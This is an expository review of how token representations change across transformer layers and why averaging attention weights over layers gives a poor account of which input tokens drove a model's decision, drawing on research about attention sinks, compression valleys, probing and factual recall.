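# Token representations across transformer layers, and averaging attention over layers to explain model decisions

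## Tokens, layers and attention weights in a transformer

A transformer is a neural network that represents a text as a sequence of vectors, one for each token (a word or piece of a word), and revises those vectors in a series of layers. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and nearly all large language models now use some version of it. Within each layer, a mechanism called attention moves information between token positions. For each position, it computes a set of weights and mixes the vectors of the other positions in those proportions.

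The weights are easy to extract, and they look like a record of which words mattered. Vaswani and colleagues suggested that attention might, as a side benefit, make models more interpretable, and many researchers have since used the weights to explain why a classifier labelled a review negative or why a language model produced a particular word. Each layer of a transformer has its own weights, usually many sets of them, so anyone who wants a single explanation has to combine them, most often by averaging.

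### One token through one layer

In the sentence "The acting was not good", the last token is "good". Before the first layer, the model looks up this token in an embedding matrix, a table with one learned vector for every item in the vocabulary. Attention by itself ignores word order, so Vaswani and colleagues added to each embedding a second vector, built from sine and cosine waves, that encodes the token's position. (Later models often encode position differently.) The sum, a list of 512 numbers in the original transformer, is the token's starting representation. We write $x_i^0$ for the starting vector at position $i$ and $x_i^l$ for the vector at the same position after layer $l$. These vectors are called token representations, or hidden states.

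Layer $l$ multiplies each incoming vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value:

$$q_i = x_i^{l-1}W_Q, \qquad k_j = x_j^{l-1}W_K, \qquad v_j = x_j^{l-1}W_V$$

The dot product of the query at position $i$ with the key at position $j$ measures how well the two match. A softmax function then turns the matches into attention weights, which lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1:

$$a_{i,j} = \frac{\exp\left(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k}\right)}{\sum_m \exp\left(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_k}\right)}$$

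Here $d_k$ is the number of entries in each query and key vector. Dot products tend to be larger when $d_k$ is large, and large scores make the gradients of the softmax very small. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ counteracts this.

Suppose the scaled scores for "good" are 2 with "not", 1 with itself and 0 with each of the other three words. The weights are then about 0.56 for "not", 0.21 for "good" and 0.08 for each of the rest. The three words with a score of 0 still get some weight because the exponential is never zero. The weights must also sum to 1, so when no token is relevant, the weight often goes to an attention sink, a token (usually the first) that receives much attention but contributes little content.

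The layer now adds up the value vectors in these proportions and multiplies the sum by an output matrix $W_O$:

$$\text{head}_i = \Big(\sum_j a_{i,j}\, v_j\Big) W_O$$

This calculation, from query to output, is one attention head. A layer runs several heads in parallel, each with its own four matrices and therefore its own attention weights. The original transformer had eight heads per layer. Vaswani and colleagues wanted different heads to pick up different kinds of information from different positions, which a single head would blur by averaging. Averaging the attention weights over heads afterwards brings back some of that blurring.

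The feed-forward block comes after attention. It multiplies each token's vector by a learned matrix, applies a simple non-linear function $g$, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. It processes each position separately, so it moves no information between tokens and has no attention weights, but it can change a token's representation substantially.

Neither block replaces the vector it receives. Each adds its output to it:

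$$\tilde{x}_i^{\,l} = x_i^{l-1} + \sum_h \text{head}_i^{\,l,h}, \qquad x_i^l = \tilde{x}_i^{\,l} + g\left(\tilde{x}_i^{\,l}W_{\text{in}}\right)W_{\text{out}}$$

These formulas leave out layer normalisation, a rescaling step. The original transformer applied it after each addition, whereas modern models apply it to the input of each block (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*).

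### The residual stream

Each block only adds to the vector at a position, so at any depth that vector is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier blocks at that position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this sum the residual stream and centres its account of transformers on it. A layer's output stays available to all later layers unless another layer cancels it.

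The same additivity holds at the output. A language model multiplies the final vector at the last position $n$ by an unembedding matrix $W_U$, which gives one raw score (a logit) for every item in the vocabulary; a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Ferrando and colleagues write the logits as a sum over components:

$$x_n^L W_U = x_n^0 W_U + \sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \text{head}_n^{\,l,h}\, W_U + \sum_{l=1}^{L} \text{FFN}_n^{\,l}\, W_U$$

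where $L$ is the number of layers, $H$ the number of heads in each and FFN the output of a feed-forward block. (With normalisation included, the sum holds once the final scaling factor is fixed.) Only the middle group of terms has attention weights attached. The token's own embedding reaches the output without passing through any head, and the feed-forward terms can be large.

Even within the middle group, attention weights describe only part of what a head does. Elhage and colleagues stress that a head does two separable things: the attention weights determine which positions it takes information from, and the value and output matrices determine what it takes and how that enters the stream. A weight of 0.56 on "not" means that 56% of the mixture comes from that position, but if the value vector there is short, the head may still add very little.

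### Where the model's answer comes from

Transformers differ in which positions can exchange information, and therefore in where their answer forms. BERT, the Google model that Devlin, Chang and colleagues introduced in *BERT* (2018), is an encoder, which means every position can draw on every other, to the left and to the right. Every BERT input begins with a special token, [CLS], that stands for no word. To classify a text, a small output layer converts the final vector for [CLS] into one probability per class. Devlin and colleagues note that this vector means little as a sentence representation until the model is fine-tuned, or trained further on a task. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) cites evidence that other tokens and intermediate layers contain useful context that the [CLS] vector discards.

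The models behind chatbots are mostly decoders, in which each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. The model enforces this by setting the scores for later positions to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights exactly zero. Only the last position has access to the whole prompt, and the model uses its final representation to compute the probabilities for the next token. The model then adds the token it produces to the sequence and makes the next prediction from the new last position. An answer of 50 tokens therefore has 50 read-out positions, each with its own attention weights, which cover one more token than those of the previous position.

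The read-out position, in general, is the position whose attention someone examines in order to explain an output. It depends on what the output is. Three sorts of output count here as token-level decisions:

- the choice of the next token, which a decoder makes at the last position;
- a label for one token, as in named-entity recognition, where a model marks each word as part of a person's name, a place and so on. As *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020) explains, the label for a word that spans several tokens typically comes from the first of them;
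- a class label for a whole text, such as "negative review", when someone wants to trace it back to particular tokens. In BERT the read-out position is then [CLS].

### A stack of attention matrices

For an input of $n$ tokens, one head in one layer produces an $n \times n$ matrix of attention weights. Row $i$ holds the weights that position $i$ gives to all positions, and each row adds up to 1. In a decoder, the entries above the diagonal are zero. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, analyse a classifier with a single layer, where only the [CLS] row of each matrix affects the prediction. In a classifier with more layers, this is true only of the last layer, because the other rows in earlier layers affect the vectors that [CLS] attends to later.

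A transformer with $L$ layers and $H$ heads per layer produces $L \times H$ attention matrices for each input text. The smaller of the two main BERT models has 12 layers of 12 heads, so it produces 144 matrices. The smallest of the three models in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on its open-weight decoders, has 32 layers of 32 heads, so it produces 1,024. According to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, which describes a widely used code library, a model can return these matrices as one block of numbers per layer, indexed by input text, head, row and column.

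| Model | Layers | Heads per layer | Attention matrices per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 12 | 12 | 144 |
| BERT-large | 24 | 16 | 384 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 32 | 1,024 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 64 | 5,120 |
| Llama 3 405B | 126 | 128 | 16,128 |

In the Llama 3 models, groups of heads share keys and values to save memory, so each layer has only 8 sets of keys and values. Each head still has its own queries and therefore its own attention matrix, so sharing doesn't reduce the number of matrices. For a prompt of 100 tokens, the 8B model's attention matrices have about 10 million entries in total, roughly half of them zero. The rows for the last position have 102,400 entries.

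Some recent models have ordinary attention matrices in only some of their layers. In Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6, three out of every four layers use linear attention, which condenses the preceding tokens into a running state of fixed size and never computes a softmax over them, so these layers have no ordinary attention matrix. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) counts 6 full-attention layers out of 24 in the small Qwen3.5-0.8B. Other recent models use full attention in every layer. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists MiniCPM5-2B and K2-Horizon, both from September 2026, among them.

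The layers without attention matrices also matter for retrieval. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) reports an experiment on how such hybrid models retrieve an item from their prompt. Removing only the earliest linear-attention layer, with all the softmax layers intact, cut retrieval accuracy to 0.05 or less in every model studied. An explanation based only on the available attention weights would miss that layer. Most research on combining attention across layers assumes the full $L \times H$ stack, so applying its results to hybrids requires care.

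### What a score per token should mean

Token attribution gives each input token a score for its influence on one output. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, writes these scores as a list of real numbers $(a_1, \dots, a_n)$, one for each of the $n$ tokens. The scores can come from attention, but other methods delete or mask a token and measure how the output changes, or use gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in each token's embedding.

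Some methods produce signed scores. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) defines a positive score as marking a token that pushed the prediction up, and a negative score as marking one that pushed it down. Raw attention weights cannot show this difference because they are never negative. For example, Lopardo and colleagues applied seven attribution methods to one prediction of a sentiment classifier. All seven identified "questionable" as highly significant, but only two, neither of them based on attention, showed that it counted against a positive verdict. The two attention-based scores, the mean and the maximum over heads, ranked "popular" as the most important word, which none of the other five methods did.

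A reader's preference for one ranking reflects what the reader thinks matters in a review, so it doesn't show which ranking is right. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two standards for explanations that are easy to confuse. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process that led to the model's output, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. They consider the confusion dangerous, and give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend along with a persuasive but unfaithful explanation of it.

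An explanation's usefulness does not show that it is accurate either. In a thought experiment by Jacovi and Goldberg, a system highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions by trusting the sensible-looking highlights and rejecting the odd ones, even though the highlights would reveal nothing about which tokens the model had used.

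The two standards also diverge in practice. Sun compared explanations that highlight single tokens, pairs of tokens and pairs of longer phrases. The phrase pairs did best on most measures, but there was a trade-off between matching the passages human annotators had marked and reducing the model's confidence when the highlighted text was removed. That fall in confidence is a common but indirect test of faithfulness. Nobody can observe a model's decision process directly and compare an explanation with it, so every test is a proxy with its own assumptions. Jacovi and Goldberg add that any explanation simplifies and will fail on some inputs, so they would ask how faithful a method is for a given model and task, rather than whether it is faithful.

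The standard of faithfulness applies to combined attention scores as much as to the weights themselves. Explaining one next-token choice by Llama 3 8B after a 100-token prompt means reducing 1,024 rows of attention weights at the read-out position to 100 scores, one per input token. The rows come from layers that do different work on vectors that keep changing, which raises the question of how to combine them.

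## What a token's representation holds at each layer

Researchers were comparing the contents of different layers before transformers took over language processing. ELMo, a 2018 language model built from recurrent networks called LSTMs, gave each word one vector per layer, and each task that used ELMo learned its own mixture of them. *Deep Contextualized Word Embeddings in Transition-Based and Graph-Based Dependency Parsing* (2019) gives the formula:

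$$\mathbf{ELMo}_k = \gamma \sum_{j=0}^{L} s_j\, h_{j,k}$$

Here $h_{j,k}$ is the vector for word $k$ at layer $j$, the weights $s_j$ come out of a softmax, so they add up to 1, and $\gamma$ rescales the sum. Because the weights are learned during training on the task, they roughly indicate which layers help with it. In the original ELMo paper, *Deep contextualized word representations* (2018), the first LSTM layer got the most weight when the vectors were fed into the input of the task's own network. This was clearest for question answering and for coreference, the task of working out which expressions refer to the same thing. *Dissecting Contextual Word Embeddings* (2018) repeated the comparison with other architectures, including a transformer, and found the largest weights below the top layers in every case. The middle layers transferred best to other tasks, while the top layers specialised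 in predicting words.

A year later, *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (2019) used learned mixing weights, along with classifiers trained on progressively more layers, to locate grammatical information in BERT. Syntax tended to become readable at lower layers than meaning. Many researchers concluded from work of this period that the low layers hold surface features such as spelling, the middle layers hold syntax, and the layers near the top hold semantics. This order holds only in aggregate, because in individual sentences BERT sometimes identified who did what to whom first and used that to determine a word's part of speech.

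### Reading a hidden state

Much of this evidence comes from linear probes. A linear probe is a simple classifier or regression that a researcher trains on the hidden states of one layer while the model itself stays frozen. Lei and Cooper (2025), in *The Representation and Recall of Interwoven Structured Knowledge in LLMs*, gave Llama models prompts about 50 chemical elements, in 11 phrasings each, and recorded the hidden state $h^l$ at the last token of every prompt. For each layer they then fitted a linear function

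$$\hat{y} = w^l \cdot h^l + b^l$$

to predict a property such as the atomic number, and scored it on prompts that the fit had not included. A high score means that the layer holds the property in a form that a linear function can extract. It doesn't mean that the model uses the property, and a low score may only mean that the layer encodes it in a less convenient form. Probing is nevertheless the standard way to place syntax in a network: *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a systematic review, found 56 studies that report where in the model syntactic information is easiest to read out.

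The logit lens needs no training. It takes the hidden state at an intermediate layer and sends it straight to the model's output step, as if the remaining layers did not exist. Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, write it as

$$p^l(w) = \text{softmax}\left(\text{LayerNorm}(h^l)\, W_U\right)[w]$$

where $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix and $[w]$ picks out the probability of word $w$. The result is a next-word prediction for every layer. An early layer may hold information in a form that $W_U$ cannot translate, so a related method, the tuned lens, first trains a small correction for each layer.

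Probes and the logit lens can give very different results for the same layer, since a layer can hold a fact well before it could produce that fact as a word. Lei and Cooper's probes predicted the elements' properties well from intermediate layers. But with the logit lens on Llama 3 8B and the prompt "The atomic number of Mg is", the answer "12" entered the 50 most probable tokens only in much later layers, after spaces and words like "and".

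Probes and lenses look for particular content. Matrix-based entropy instead describes the overall shape of a layer's representations, by measuring how many directions the token vectors spread over. To calculate it, stack the vectors of an $n$-token prompt as the rows of a matrix $X$ and find its singular values $\sigma_1 \geq \sigma_2 \geq \dots \geq \sigma_r$, which measure how far the rows extend along each of a set of perpendicular directions. Then turn the squared singular values into shares and take their entropy:

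$$H(X) = -\sum_{j=1}^{r} p_j \log p_j, \qquad p_j = \frac{\sigma_j^2}{\sum_k \sigma_k^2}$$

If four directions have equal shares, the entropy is 2 bits. If one has 97% and the other three 1% each, it falls to about 0.24 bits.

### Middle layers make better embeddings

A text embedding is a single vector that represents a whole text, usually for search, clustering or classification. It usually came from a model's last layer. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) tested embeddings from every layer of several models on 32 tasks from a standard text-embedding benchmark. The models included the decoders Pythia and Llama 3, the encoder BERT, and Mamba, which processes text with a running state instead of attention. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often around the middle.

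Skean and colleagues also tracked entropy through the layers. In Pythia it dropped sharply in the middle and then recovered, a pattern now known as a compression valley. Larger Pythia models had deeper valleys. BERT's entropy stayed high throughout, and Mamba's was fairly flat. Of the five image models, only AIM had a valley. AIM predicts an image patch by patch, much as a decoder predicts words. Its accuracy peaked at intermediate layers, whereas the accuracy of the other four kept rising to the last layer. Skean and colleagues concluded that autoregressive training, in which a model learns to predict the next item from the preceding ones, causes the valley.

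They attribute the quality of the middle layers to compression, which discards noise and keeps what matters. This explanation fits Pythia well but BERT less well, because BERT's intermediate layers also outperform its last one although they compress very little. Something else must contribute, and the simplest candidate is that the last layer of any language model specialises in the model's training task, as ELMo-era work had already suggested.

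### Massive activations and attention sinks

The compression valley is caused by a few entries in the vectors of a few tokens, which grow to thousands of times the normal size in the middle layers of most decoders. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) found that these massive activations concentrate attention on very few tokens. According to *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025), they occur on specific types of token and in the same few vector entries, and stay largely constant through most intermediate layers. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces their appearance to one layer, after which their direction barely changes.

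The token in question is typically the first one, often a special beginning-of-sequence marker with no content of its own. It is also the usual attention sink. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, measure sinks with two quantities taken from earlier work. The sink score of position $k$ in head $h$ of layer $l$ is the average attention weight that the position receives:

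$$\text{sink-score}_k^{\,l,h} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} a_{t,k}^{\,l,h}$$

The sink rate of a layer is the share of its heads in which this score reaches a threshold $\tau$, normally 0.3:

$$\text{sink-rate}_k^{\,l} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{1}\left[\text{sink-score}_k^{\,l,h} \geq \tau\right]$$

If the first token receives an average attention weight of at least 0.3 in 24 of a layer's 32 heads, the layer's sink rate for that token is 0.75.

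*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) explains why an attention sink contributes so little. The first token has an unusual key, so other positions attend to it strongly, but its value vector is small, so it adds almost nothing to them. Anyone who averages attention weights has to account for these large weights, because they overstate the first token's contribution.

### How one long vector forces compression

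Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues measured entropy, sink rate and the length of the first token's vector in six models, over 7,500 grade-school maths problems. At the layer where the first token's vector grew by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, entropy fell below 0.5 bits and the sink rate rose towards 1. Layer-to-layer changes in vector length correlated with changes in entropy (−0.9 on average) and, less strongly, with changes in sink rate (0.58). The transition happened at a fixed layer in each model, whatever the input. In Pythia 410M, it was layer 5. The pattern formed early in training, around step 1,000 of 143,000.

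The link between vector length and entropy is a mathematical necessity. Let $M = \lVert x_1 \rVert^2$ be the squared length of the first token's vector and $R = \sum_{i \geq 2} \lVert x_i \rVert^2$ the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. Let $\theta_i$ be the angle between $x_i$ and $x_1$, and define

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{i \geq 2} \lVert x_i \rVert^2 \cos^2\theta_i$$

which is 0 if the other vectors are all perpendicular to the first and 1 if they all lie along the same line. Then the largest singular value satisfies

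$$\sigma_1^2 \;\geq\; M + \alpha R$$

The square of the largest singular value is the maximum of $\lVert Xv \rVert^2$ over all vectors $v$ of length 1, so any such $v$ gives a lower bound. One choice is the direction of the first token, $v = x_1/\lVert x_1 \rVert$. The first row then contributes $M$ and each other row contributes $\lVert x_i \rVert^2\cos^2\theta_i$, which gives the lower bound $M + \alpha R$.

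The squared singular values always add up to $M + R$. Writing $c = M/R$, the share of the largest one is therefore at least

$$p_1 \;\geq\; \frac{c + \alpha}{c + 1}$$

Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens and the first vector is 100 times as long as each of the others. Then $M = 10{,}000$ and $R = 99$ in units of an ordinary vector's squared length, so $c$ is about 101. Even if all the other vectors are perpendicular to the first, one direction holds at least 99% of the total. The entropy is then at most about 0.14 bits, which it reaches when the remaining 1% is spread as evenly as possible. With 100 equal directions, it would be 6.6 bits. In the middle layers of Pythia 410M, the measured entropy was almost equal to this kind of upper limit.

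Matrix-based entropy weights each token by its squared length, so one enormous vector among 100 can bring the entropy close to zero even if the other 99 stay as varied as before. But *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) explains that, because of layer normalisation, what a block computes depends far more on the direction of a hidden state than on its size. A compression valley, the drop in entropy in the middle of a decoder, is therefore weak evidence that the content words have lost information.

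To test causation, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed the massive activation. In Llama 3 8B it arises in the first layer's feed-forward block, so they deleted only that block's contribution to the first token's vector. The vector then stayed within about twice the length of the others, instead of being at least a hundred times as long. Entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of dropping to 0.02, and the sink rate, normally between 0.85 and 1, was zero at every depth. Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B build up their massive activations in several stages, and deleting one stage reduced compression only partly.

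The effect on compression follows from the theorem, but the effect on sinks is less general. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues mention models in which sinks survived after compression had gone, and *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) showed that either massive activations or sinks can disappear without the other, with no measurable loss in language modelling. Sinks formed in other ways when normalisation no longer supported them. Models can therefore make sinks without massive activations, although current models usually rely on them.

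### Mixing, compression and refinement

From these measurements, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues built a general account of how decoders use their depth. The account divides the network into three phases by relative depth, which is a layer's position as a percentage of the total number of layers.

| Phase | Relative depth | Typical attention | First token's vector compared with the others |
|---|---|---|---|
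| Mixing | 0–20% | Spread over many tokens | Similar length |
| Compression | 20–85% | Mostly on the first token | Often over 1,000 times as long |
| Refinement | 85–100% | Sharp, on the token itself or its neighbours | Less than 10 times as long |

In the mixing phase, tokens gather context from each other. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues measured this with a mixing score, the average entropy of the rows of an attention matrix, which is high when each position spreads its attention widely. The score starts at 0.7 or more and falls to between 0.3 and 0.4 once massive activations appear. Early mixing hardly varies with the input.

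During the compression phase, most heads attend mainly to the sink, so little information moves between positions, while the feed-forward blocks continue to process each token separately. The strength of the sink in the middle layers varies from prompt to prompt, so some heads that are idle on one text are active on another.

In the refinement phase, the vectors become similar in length again, mainly because the content tokens' vectors grow. This growth begins well before the phase, at 40% to 60% depth. During refinement, heads attend to specific positions, such as the token itself or the one just before it, and the model adjusts each position's prediction.

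The percentages are approximate. In some models the mixing phase is a single layer, and Llama 3 8B has a massive activation in almost all of its layers. Gemma 7B reaches the same imbalance by starting with long vectors for all tokens and shortening every one except the first token's. Bloom 1.7B, which encodes position differently from the other models in the comparison, returns to broad mixing in its last layers. Gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, alternates between full attention and attention to a local window, and its sinks appear and disappear with the alternation. These models are all decoders, and BERT's steady entropy gives no reason to expect the same phases in an encoder.

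### Why the best layer depends on the task

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues repeated the embedding experiment on a wider set of larger decoders. Embeddings from between 25% and 75% depth performed best, beating those from early and late layers by 10% to 20%. In next-word prediction with the logit lens, however, perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text; lower is better) fell from more than 10,000 in the early layers to between 10 and 25 at the end. In several models, it fell most steeply in the last phase.

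The contrast also appears when both tests use the same texts. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues ran both on ARC Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions. A linear probe trained on the hidden states was most accurate between 25% and 75% depth, then declined. When they used the logit lens to read the model's own choice of answer at each layer, accuracy stayed nearly flat until roughly halfway through the network and then climbed. The information that separates the answers was easiest to extract in the middle layers, but the model needed the remaining layers to turn it into a prediction.

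Lei and Cooper's experiment suggests why late layers get worse as embeddings. They trained probes to recover an element's group (its column in the periodic table) from prompts that asked only about its atomic number. Up to the intermediate layers, the probes worked as well as they did with prompts about the group itself, but in the later layers they worked much less well. Phrasing the prompt as a question also hurt the late-layer probes, probably because the next token was then likely to be a filler such as "The", which can be predicted without the fact. The last layers keep what the next token requires, while other knowledge that a search engine or classifier may need fades.

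No single layer is best for predicting human behaviour. Kuribayashi and colleagues took word probabilities from every layer of 21 language models and used them to predict how long people take to read each word. For one collection of stories, layers at 20% to 40% depth best predicted self-paced reading times, improving the fit more than three times as much as the last fifth of the network did. For the same stories, the last fifth was best by a wide margin at predicting times in the Maze task, a slower task in which people choose the right continuation at each word. Earlier studies had looked only at the last layer and concluded that large models match human reading less closely than small ones do. For brain imaging, *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 studies and found some support for an advantage of intermediate layers.

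### Where a fact becomes available

A probe can find a fact in a layer that the model never uses to retrieve it, so researchers have to intervene to find out when the model has processed a fact enough. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) used prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". They copied the name's representation from one layer into all later layers at the same position, which stops further processing of the name while the rest of the prompt is processed as usual. The earliest layer from which the copied representation still leads the model to answer "German" is where the name has been processed enough.

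Over 2,000 prompts per model, this happened on average at layer 4.6 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and at layer 8.0 of 36 in Qwen3 8B, or 14% and 22% of the way through the model. A few facts needed 15 or 20 layers. Hochman and colleagues then looked for the smallest sufficient set of layers for each fact by feeding the other layers the representation of a different person, such as Bill Gates. Most facts needed several layers, and 33% of the sets in Llama and 79% of those in Qwen had a gap of at least one layer.

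For about four facts in five, a different set of layers could also produce the answer. These alternatives were longer and ended later, at layer 14 on average in Llama and 18 in Qwen. It is unclear whether the models use them in normal operation. If they do, removing one layer and seeing no change would not prove that the layer was irrelevant, since another may have replaced it.

*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) measured how well a linear read-out could identify the answer from the subject's hidden state. The score peaked at about 75% depth in all three models it tested on facts from Wikipedia. This is compatible with the earlier result that, by 14% or 22% depth, the name's representation contains enough for the rest of the model to produce the answer. A linear read-out needs the answer itself to be present in the vector in a form it can read, which takes more layers.

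Models also differ in whether attention or feed-forward layers supply a recalled fact. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that blocking early feed-forward layers sharply reduced recall in most GPT models and in Llama 3.1 8B. In most Qwen models and the smaller Llama 3.2 3B, blocking early attention layers had this effect. Attention weights are thus closer to the source of a recalled fact in some models than in others.

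### What the second half of the network does

If a name's representation is complete so early, the later layers must be doing something else. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) studied this, mainly in Llama 3.1 70B, by comparing the length of what each layer adds to the residual stream with the length of the stream itself. The ratio was fairly steady through the first half of the network, dropped sharply around the middle, and grew again only in the last few layers. The drop was largest for attention.

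They then skipped one layer at a time and measured how much the outputs of later layers changed. If $\Delta^l = x^l - x^{l-1}$ is what layer $l$ normally adds and $\bar{\Delta}^l$ is what it adds after the skip, the relative change is

$$\frac{\lVert \Delta^l - \bar{\Delta}^l \rVert}{\lVert \Delta^l \rVert}$$

Csordás and colleagues found that skipping a layer in the first half of the network changed later layers a great deal, while skipping one in the second half changed them little. The late layers still mattered about as much as the early ones for the prediction at the current position. But when they skipped layers only at earlier positions, the second half had almost no influence on later tokens. Logit lens results are consistent with this, since the lens's predictions quickly approach the final one from about the middle of the network onwards. So a late representation is mostly used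 for the next-token prediction at its own position, and other positions use information from earlier layers.

Csordás and colleagues found that the same layers mattered for easy and hard maths problems, and for questions that needed few or many reasoning steps, so harder problems did not make the model use more depth. They also trained linear maps between the hidden states of Qwen 2.5 1.5B and those of the deeper Qwen 2.5 14B. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests that the larger model spreads similar work over more layers. This match also justifies comparing models by percentage of depth, as most of the studies here do.

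These results need some caution because most of the main measurements used 10 maths problems, and the comparison of difficulty used 20 examples per level. Csordás and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on maths, and these used more layers for later steps of a calculation, so the fixed depth may come from how large models learn rather than from the architecture. The finding that the two halves of the layers have different functions has better support, since several different measurements change at the same point.

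### Combining layers instead of choosing one

If different layers hold different information, combining them might work better than using any single layer. ELMo did this early on with a weighted sum of its layers, and Ulanovski, Blyachman and Bechler-Speicher (2026) tested a similar sum on modern models in *Improving LLM Final Representations with Inter-Layer Geometry*. They averaged the token vectors within each layer to get one vector per layer, then compared ways of combining these vectors on five classification tasks and four models. The learned weighted sum did worse than the best single layer in all 20 pairings of task and model, and worse than the last layer alone in 11 of them.

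Their own method treats the layers as nodes in a network and passes information between them through a small trained model before merging them. It beat the best single layer by 25 percentage points on average and the last layer by 33. Some of that gain comes from training a more flexible classifier rather than from combining layers. For Llama 3 8B, the method beat the plain last layer by 28 points across the five tasks, but its lead was only 4 points when the last layer was given a small neural network of its own.

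Ulanovski and colleagues also estimated how much each layer contributed to the combined predictions, and found that all layers contributed about equally. Neighbouring layers share most of their content through the residual stream, so a trained model can use many of them almost interchangeably, and their equal contributions do not establish that every layer should get the same weight. The plain weighted sum could also have learned equal weights, yet it performed worse than the best single layer every time. The finding is also about hidden states and does not carry over to attention weights, which record how information moved between positions, not what the vectors there contained.

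## Why attention at one layer does not point back to input tokens

In the first layer, each attention weight refers to a single word. If a head at the last position of "The acting was not good" gives position 4 a weight of 0.56, that weight applies only to "not", because the vector there is the word's embedding with its position code. One layer later, the vector at position 5 contains information from both "good" and "not". If a read-out position attends to position 5, its weight may reflect the phrase "not good", although a chart of the weights would highlight only "good".

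After a single layer of BERT, any vector can contain information from every token, whereas in a decoder the vector at position 1 only contains information from its own token, at every layer.

### How much of its own token a vector keeps

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured this mixing in BERT-base. Their method, Hidden Token Attribution, uses gradients to calculate how strongly the vector at position $j$ after layer $l$ responds to a small change in the embedding of each input token $i$:

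$$c_{i,j}^{\,l} = \frac{\lVert \partial x_j^l / \partial x_i^0 \rVert}{\sum_k \lVert \partial x_j^l / \partial x_k^0 \rVert}$$

Each vector's shares add up to 1 across all input tokens. Brunner and colleagues calculated them for 408 sentence pairs averaging 58 tokens.

| After layer | Median share of the position's own token | Positions where another token has a larger share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.6% | 0% |
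| 6 | 14.4% | 18% |
| 12 (last) | 10.7% | 30% |

If 58 tokens contributed equally, each would account for about 1.7%, so a token still has an outsized influence at its own position in the last layer. But nearly 90% of the influence there comes from other tokens, mostly close neighbours, and distant tokens gain influence in the deeper layers.

In a second experiment, Brunner and colleagues tested whether they could identify the token each vector started from. For each layer, they trained a linear map from hidden states back to input embeddings, then picked the nearest embedding among the tokens of the same text. This identified 93% of tokens correctly even in the last layer. The two results are compatible because identifying a token only requires its mapped vector to be closer to the right embedding than to a few dozen others. The vector at position 5 can still be matched to "good" even when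 other words mostly determine it.

Recovery of token identity is less steady in newer models. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) trained similar probes on Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and two embedding models, and made the test harder by having the probes choose from the whole vocabulary. The probes identified tokens easily in the earliest layers and did worst around the middle. Their performance then partly recovered before declining again near the end.

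Strictly speaking, mixing destroys no information about the prompt. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that in a standard decoder, two different prompts almost surely produce different vectors at the last position. They found no exceptions in billions of comparisons on six models. They also reconstructed exact prompts from the hidden states of a single layer by trying candidate tokens one position at a time until the vectors matched. But this helps little with attribution, because a vector that identifies the entire prompt identifies the irrelevant words as well as the relevant ones.

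### Attention weights and input contributions drift apart

Pascual, Brunner and Wattenhofer (2020), in *Telling BERT's Full Story*, measured how mixing changes what attention weights mean. For every head in BERT-base, they used the gradient method to calculate how much each hidden state entering that layer contributed to the head's output, and how much each original input token did. They then correlated each set of contributions with the head's attention weights over 1,800 texts.

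Attention weights had a correlation above 0.85 with the contributions of the hidden states in 90% of heads. Their correlation with the contributions of the input tokens was below 0.5 for most heads after four layers, and the median was below 0.25 in the last four layers. These contributions were estimated with gradients, and the errors in that approximation may grow over many layers. But the same method matched attention well over a single layer, so the mixing of information between tokens is more likely to explain most of the gap.

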